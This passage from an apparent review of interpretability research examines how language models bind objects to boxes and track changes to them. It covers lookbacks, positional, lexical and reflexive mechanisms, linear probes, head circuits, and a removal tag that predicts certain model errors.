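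In the box task, the address at "apple" would be "first object", the payload would be the word itself, and the pointer at the last token would also be "first object". The value fetchers perform this last step. According to Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, a lookback is fundamentally different from what an induction head does. For induction, the model copies information about a word only to the token that follows it, whereas in a lookback it copies the same reference both to the token that holds the payload and to the token that will need it.

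Prakash, Shapira and colleagues mostly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, with short stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model answers using two lookbacks. The first uses the order of the person and the container to find the order of the drink ("second drink"). The second uses that order to find the drink itself ("coffee").

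The clearest test is to patch the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from one story into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the people and containers and uses new drinks, so that its answer is "tea", the first drink. If the last token holds the word itself, patching from the second story into the original should produce "tea". If it holds only a pointer to the first drink, patching should produce "beer", the first drink in the original story. The model answered "beer" when the patched layer was between 34 and 52, and "tea" when it was after 56. The model therefore seems to use the pointer to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

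A further test used stories in which one person can see the other. Changing the sentence about visibility altered the answer only up to about layer 23, and changing the tokens after it did so only from about layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were changed together. This is expected if the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, since changing only one would leave them mismatched.

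All of these experiments used 80 story pairs that the model had answered correctly. They covered only two people and two objects, and rough information about order is enough to tell two items apart.

### When position is not enough

Longer lists expose a weakness in the position account. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They found that models combine three mechanisms:

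- The positional mechanism looks for the item at a given place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that goes with the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has picked up earlier in the text.

In their version of the box task, the model must name the box that holds a given object. They patched the last token's residual stream from a second prompt into the first prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

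| Place in list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle, Box C | bottle, Box Q |
| 2 | pen, Box A | ball, Box A |
| 3 | ball, Box Q | pen, Box C |
| 4 | rock, Box N | rock, Box N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |

Without patching, the answer to the first prompt is N. A positional signal from the second prompt means "third", which leads to Q in the first prompt. A lexical signal means "the box with the pen", which leads to A. A reflexive signal means "Box C", which leads to C.

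With 20 items, position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were close to the right place, as if position gave only a rough location. This seems to happen because the model represents neighbouring middle positions too similarly. In the activations, the first and last positions were easy to tell apart, while the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. The other two mechanisms give sharper signals, which help the model choose among neighbours.

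Whether the lexical or the reflexive mechanism helps depends on word order. In a decoder-only model, a token can't attend to later tokens, so in "The apple is in Box F" the activations at "apple" contain nothing about "F". The lexical mechanism therefore can't find "apple" at the end of the prompt by searching for a token marked "F". In the reflexive mechanism, the first "F" can pick up a pointer to "apple", the second "F" can copy it from the first, and the last token can use it to find "apple". Models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, as here, and more on the lexical one when it came last.

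In the Llama-7B circuit, a reflexive pointer would take the same route as the position signal, from the first "F" to the second and then to the last token. The tests from 2024 could not have detected one in the position heads, because the second prompt always used different objects, and a pointer to "cup" has nothing to retrieve in a text without that word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed this kind of failure in Gemma 2 2B, where a patched pointer to an absent word did not produce that word. The same patch did produce it one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The position heads in Llama-7B may therefore carry more than position, which could help explain why patching them often did not change the answer.

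To measure how well the three mechanisms together predict a model's answers, they gave each item $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select, and a bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, so it can spread over several items in the middle. The other two terms each add weight to a single item, and the amount also depends on that item's place.

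On a task about musicians in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44 when all its probability was on one item, lower than the 0.50 for treating all 20 items as equally likely. With the bell curve and no other mechanism, position scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in each group the question asked for. The other mechanisms improve the predictions, but by less than the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 suggests.

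The general pattern held in all nine models on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks. In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms should point to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the main one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated.

### Heads or subspaces?

Binding IDs and lookbacks both put the important information in subspaces, which are sets of directions in the residual stream. The subspace looks like a better unit than the head for describing what the model represents. A binding vector has a precise effect that experimenters can reverse and even reuse on another task. Most of the value fetcher heads fit their label only loosely, and one head in layer 11 has three labels. In the lookback study, patching only a subspace at the last token changed the answer in the same way as patching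 the whole residual stream.

But only attention heads move information between tokens in these models, so a subspace alone can't explain how "apple" reaches the end of the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also patched whole residual-stream vectors, which doesn't show which heads wrote the signal or which will read it. Their three mechanisms could belong to separate sets of heads, or the same heads could use all three signals at once.

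A more precise role for a value fetcher might therefore be "matches the order signal at the last token with the order signal at an object, then copies the object". This description identifies both the head and the subspaces it reads, much like the pairs of features that Luger and colleagues used to explain attention in Claude Haiku 3.5. If this description is right, removing the order signal from the value fetchers' queries alone should make them attend to the wrong objects, while removing other directions of the same size should not.

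## Do these heads keep track when the situation changes?

In the models examined so far, the heads don't seem to keep a running record. When a text moves objects between boxes and then asks about one box, the model gathers the relevant information at the end of the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* by adding three operations to the box task: putting a new object in a box, removing an object, and moving one between boxes. They found that the heads that handle putting resemble the four groups in Llama-7B, but they found no such circuit for removal.

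### How well models follow changes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the original version of the task, with seven boxes and up to 12 operations. They report accuracy by the number of operations that affect the box in question, because a model can copy the opening description if no operation affects that box. Their reanalysis of an earlier study shows why this breakdown matters. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas reported that a classifier could read 75% to 76% of entity states from the activations of two language models. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6% of cases in one of the 2021 study's datasets, the container hadn't changed or had ended up empty. In the remaining cases, the classifier was right only 3.1% of the time.

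GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial state. The best GPT-3.5 model was still right in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the same box. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on code as well as text, so Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches models to track entities.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing base models with versions trained further on code. Code clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but made little difference to Llama 2 7B or Gemma 8B. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent gain. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, scored 64.9% on cases with at least one operation. Llama-7B, in which Prakash and colleagues traced the four groups of heads, scored 97.9% with no operations and 4.3% with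 one or more, so whatever those heads do for a fixed list, they are not enough to follow changes.

Some of the difficulty may come from the box format. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories in which objects move between places, and asked where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, while people averaged 75% to 79%. Even Pythia-410M matched people when it only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one. But people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, while a model can attend to the whole story as it answers. Finding one object is also easier than listing everything in a box.

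Accuracy also depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares problems that overwrite a variable, such as x = 2, with problems that depend on its current value, such as x = x + 5 or swapping x and y. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on overwriting. On the other problems, their accuracy fell to chance once the text reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B scored about 90% on overwriting but were at chance on swaps, regardless of length.

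The box task is closer to overwriting. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" gives the apple's new location, so a model can place the apple by finding the last operation that names it, without knowing what else was in either box. Kim and Schuster also tried operations that move "the contents" of a box without naming them, so this shortcut doesn't work. On this version, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the level of informed guessing as the number of operations grew.

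### Is there a running record?

Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B, which is poor at the full task. With no examples in the prompt, it listed exactly the right objects in 2% to 29% of cases, depending on the number of operations, even when the researchers excluded empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B, given two examples, was right 91% of the time after one operation and 57% after seven. For most experiments, the researchers therefore kept only prompts on which the model got the first word of the answer right.

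If a model updated its record of the boxes as it read, the full record should be available by the end of the prompt. To test this, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's activations. The probes read the residual stream at the last token, "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set predicted which of the seven boxes held each object, if any. In CodeLlama-13B, its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for chance. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

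The second figure overstates the probe's success, because most of the objects mentioned are not in the queried box and a probe that always answered "no" would score over 80%. Tang and colleagues also report that the probe found 63% of the objects in the box and that 57% of its "yes" answers were right, which is better evidence that the information is there. At the box number in the question, two tokens earlier, these figures were 36% and 9%. They were 29% and 13% at the box numbers in the operations, where a model that updated each box as it went along should hold that box's current contents. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of the queried box only at the end.

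These probes would miss a record spread over many tokens or stored in a form that a linear classifier can't decode. Their results are still evidence against the model carrying forward a single up-to-date summary.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model processes the operations in parallel. If it instead applied them one after another at the last token, using a few layers for each, a probe should be able to read the contents from before the last operation at an earlier layer than the final contents. They found no such order in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. The earlier contents were readable at about the same layers as the final ones, but less accurately, as one would expect if the probe were detecting objects common to both.

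### Small models trained on rearrangements

Transformers can learn to combine changes in order. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mainly Pythia-160M, to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

The models did not follow the steps one at a time. They combined neighbouring rearrangements into longer ones, which works because rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Let $C_l(t)$ be the combined rearrangement that the activations at step $t$ represent after layer $l$, with $C_0(t)$ the single rearrangement at that step. Each layer joins two neighbouring stretches of equal length, the earlier one first:

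$$C_l(t) = C_{l-1}(t - 2^{l-1}) \cdot C_{l-1}(t)$$

The stretch therefore doubles with every layer, covering the last $2^l$ steps after layer $l$. With eight swaps, for example, the last token would represent the combined effect of two swaps after one layer, four after two layers and all eight after three. One hundred steps would need seven layers. Results from activation patching and probes both fitted this pattern. The amount of early text that the model no longer needed grew roughly exponentially with depth, and so did the share of final orders that a probe could read.

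Some models also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. These models had early heads that attend to the rearrangements made up of an odd number of swaps. Li and colleagues call these parity heads and found none in the models without the shortcut. Two models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different methods, so a head role found in one model may be absent from the other, even on this simple task.

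Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the box task names each object in the operation that affects it, so a model can look up "apple" without working out every intermediate state. Training may also matter, since Li and colleagues rewarded their models for the right state after every step, a signal that ordinary text rarely provides. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn swaps when trained on sequences followed by the final state, even at the lengths used in training.

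### Different heads for the same job

To find out how models handle a put operation, Tang and colleagues used prompts in which the queried box has one object from the opening description and another that arrives later. They traced the heads behind each object separately with path patching. Both searches found the four groups known from Llama-7B. These are the number of heads in each group in CodeLlama-13B:

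| Group | Object in the description | Object put in later |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 10 | 21 |
| Position detectors | 25 | 40 |
| Position transmitters | 26 | 20 |
| Value fetchers | 45 | 37 |

The two circuits share many value fetchers and some position transmitters, but very few structure readers or position detectors. So the early heads that link an object to its box are mostly different when the object arrives later. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern.

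To test whether different heads do the same job, Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads in a circuit with its counterpart from the other circuit. They then mean-ablated all the heads outside this mixed circuit and checked whether the right object was still among the top predictions. In CodeLlama-13B, the swap worked best for the structure readers, even though the two circuits share few of them. This is evidence of a common function, but a swap can also succeed because the group matters little, and the structure readers mattered little in Llama-7B. The evidence is weaker for the position detectors, which were the only group that did not transfer well in Gemma-2-2B and seemed to favour one kind of object over the other.

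The information that the heads pass on is more clearly shared. Suppose the original prompt describes an apple in Box 1 and a jade in Box 2, then puts a map in Box 3 and a photo in Box 1. A second prompt uses other objects, and its Box 1 contains the second object described and the first one added later. Both prompts ask about Box 1. If patching from the second prompt transfers position, the model should now name the jade and the map, because they are the second object described and the first one added in the original prompt. When the patching was done in the middle layers, the model often gave this answer.

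Tang and colleagues then searched for the smallest subspace of the residual stream that had this effect. The subspace they found for described objects worked just as well for objects put in later, and vice versa. The two subspaces overlapped most around layers 15 to 25. The signals that the value fetchers use to copy the object also shared a subspace, in later layers.

The heads that perform a function can therefore change while the function stays the same. Researchers who traced this circuit only on descriptions would have a largely wrong list of early heads for objects that arrive later, but they would still be right about what the later heads receive. The lists also depend on the cut-off researchers choose. In Gemma-2-2B, the automatic cut-off selected too few heads for the put circuit, so Tang and colleagues added more until the circuit reached 90% of the full model's performance.

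CodeLlama-13B has both circuits but often fails to combine them. After a single put operation, it gave the complete answer only 19% of the time. It usually named either the objects from the description or the ones just added, but rarely both.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared an object's logit with and without a sentence that removes it. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer that the answer should be an object. The removed object gained much less than the others, so it fell behind them in the ranking. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the sentence removed the object from a box the question was not about.

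This suggests that the model suppresses the object everywhere, not just in one box. That causes no errors in the original task because each object occurs only once, so suppressing the jar everywhere has the same result as removing it from Box 2.

They next looked for the signal behind this suppression. They trained probes to tell whether a given object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. Early layers held this information at both the object and the box number in the removal sentence. To test which position the model uses, they erased the directions the probes relied on at each one. Erasing them at the object in one early layer often made the model name the removed object again, but erasing them at the box number had no such effect, even across many layers.

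For removals, the model therefore relies on a tag on the object. It apparently doesn't use the information at the box number, which could have tied the removal to one box. That information also becomes harder to read as more operations accumulate, while the tag stays fairly stable. For put operations, however, erasing the signal at the box number does remove the new object from the answer.

When an object is moved, the model seems to tag it as removed and also add a signal at its new box that the object is now there. The model can name the object in its new box only if that signal outweighs the removal tag.

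### Failures that the tag predicts

A removal tag that doesn't specify a box should cause errors that the original task can't reveal. Suppose a pill is in Box 0 and a hat is in Box 3, and the text then continues "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 0 contains no hat, so the hat is still in Box 3. But the model still puts a removal tag on "hat", and the tag isn't limited to Box 0. When the question asks about Box 3, the model ranks the hat below the other objects and leaves it out.

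Tang and colleagues tested this case and two others with 300 prompts each, then erased the tag in the prompts that failed. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the single layer that worked best recovered the object.

| Case | 13B failures | 13B repaired | 70B failures | 70B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
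| Remove one of two identical objects in different boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The case with identical objects is the fairest test. A reader told to remove the hat from Box 0 might reasonably assume the writer had confused the boxes, but if Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removing the one in Box 0 clearly leaves the other. CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out anyway, so some of its failures may be unrelated to the tag. The repairs are better evidence because erasing the tag restored the missing object in about three quarters of these failures in both models.

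The last case differs because the model has to recognise that the put came after the removal, and Tang and colleagues think that erasing a tag can't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B failed on only about 1% of 300 prompts, so it must have some way to override the tag. Its 50% repair rate means little because it is based on about three failures.

It is unknown which heads read the tag. Value fetchers might attend less to a tagged object, or other heads might lower its logit, as the Negative Name Movers do for names in GPT-2 small. Tang and colleagues tested whether the removal sentence passes on the object's position, as descriptions and put operations do. They patched in activations from a prompt that removed an object at a different place in the list. Even when they patched the whole sentence, the answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases, so position is probably not the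 main signal. They found no circuit of heads for removal.
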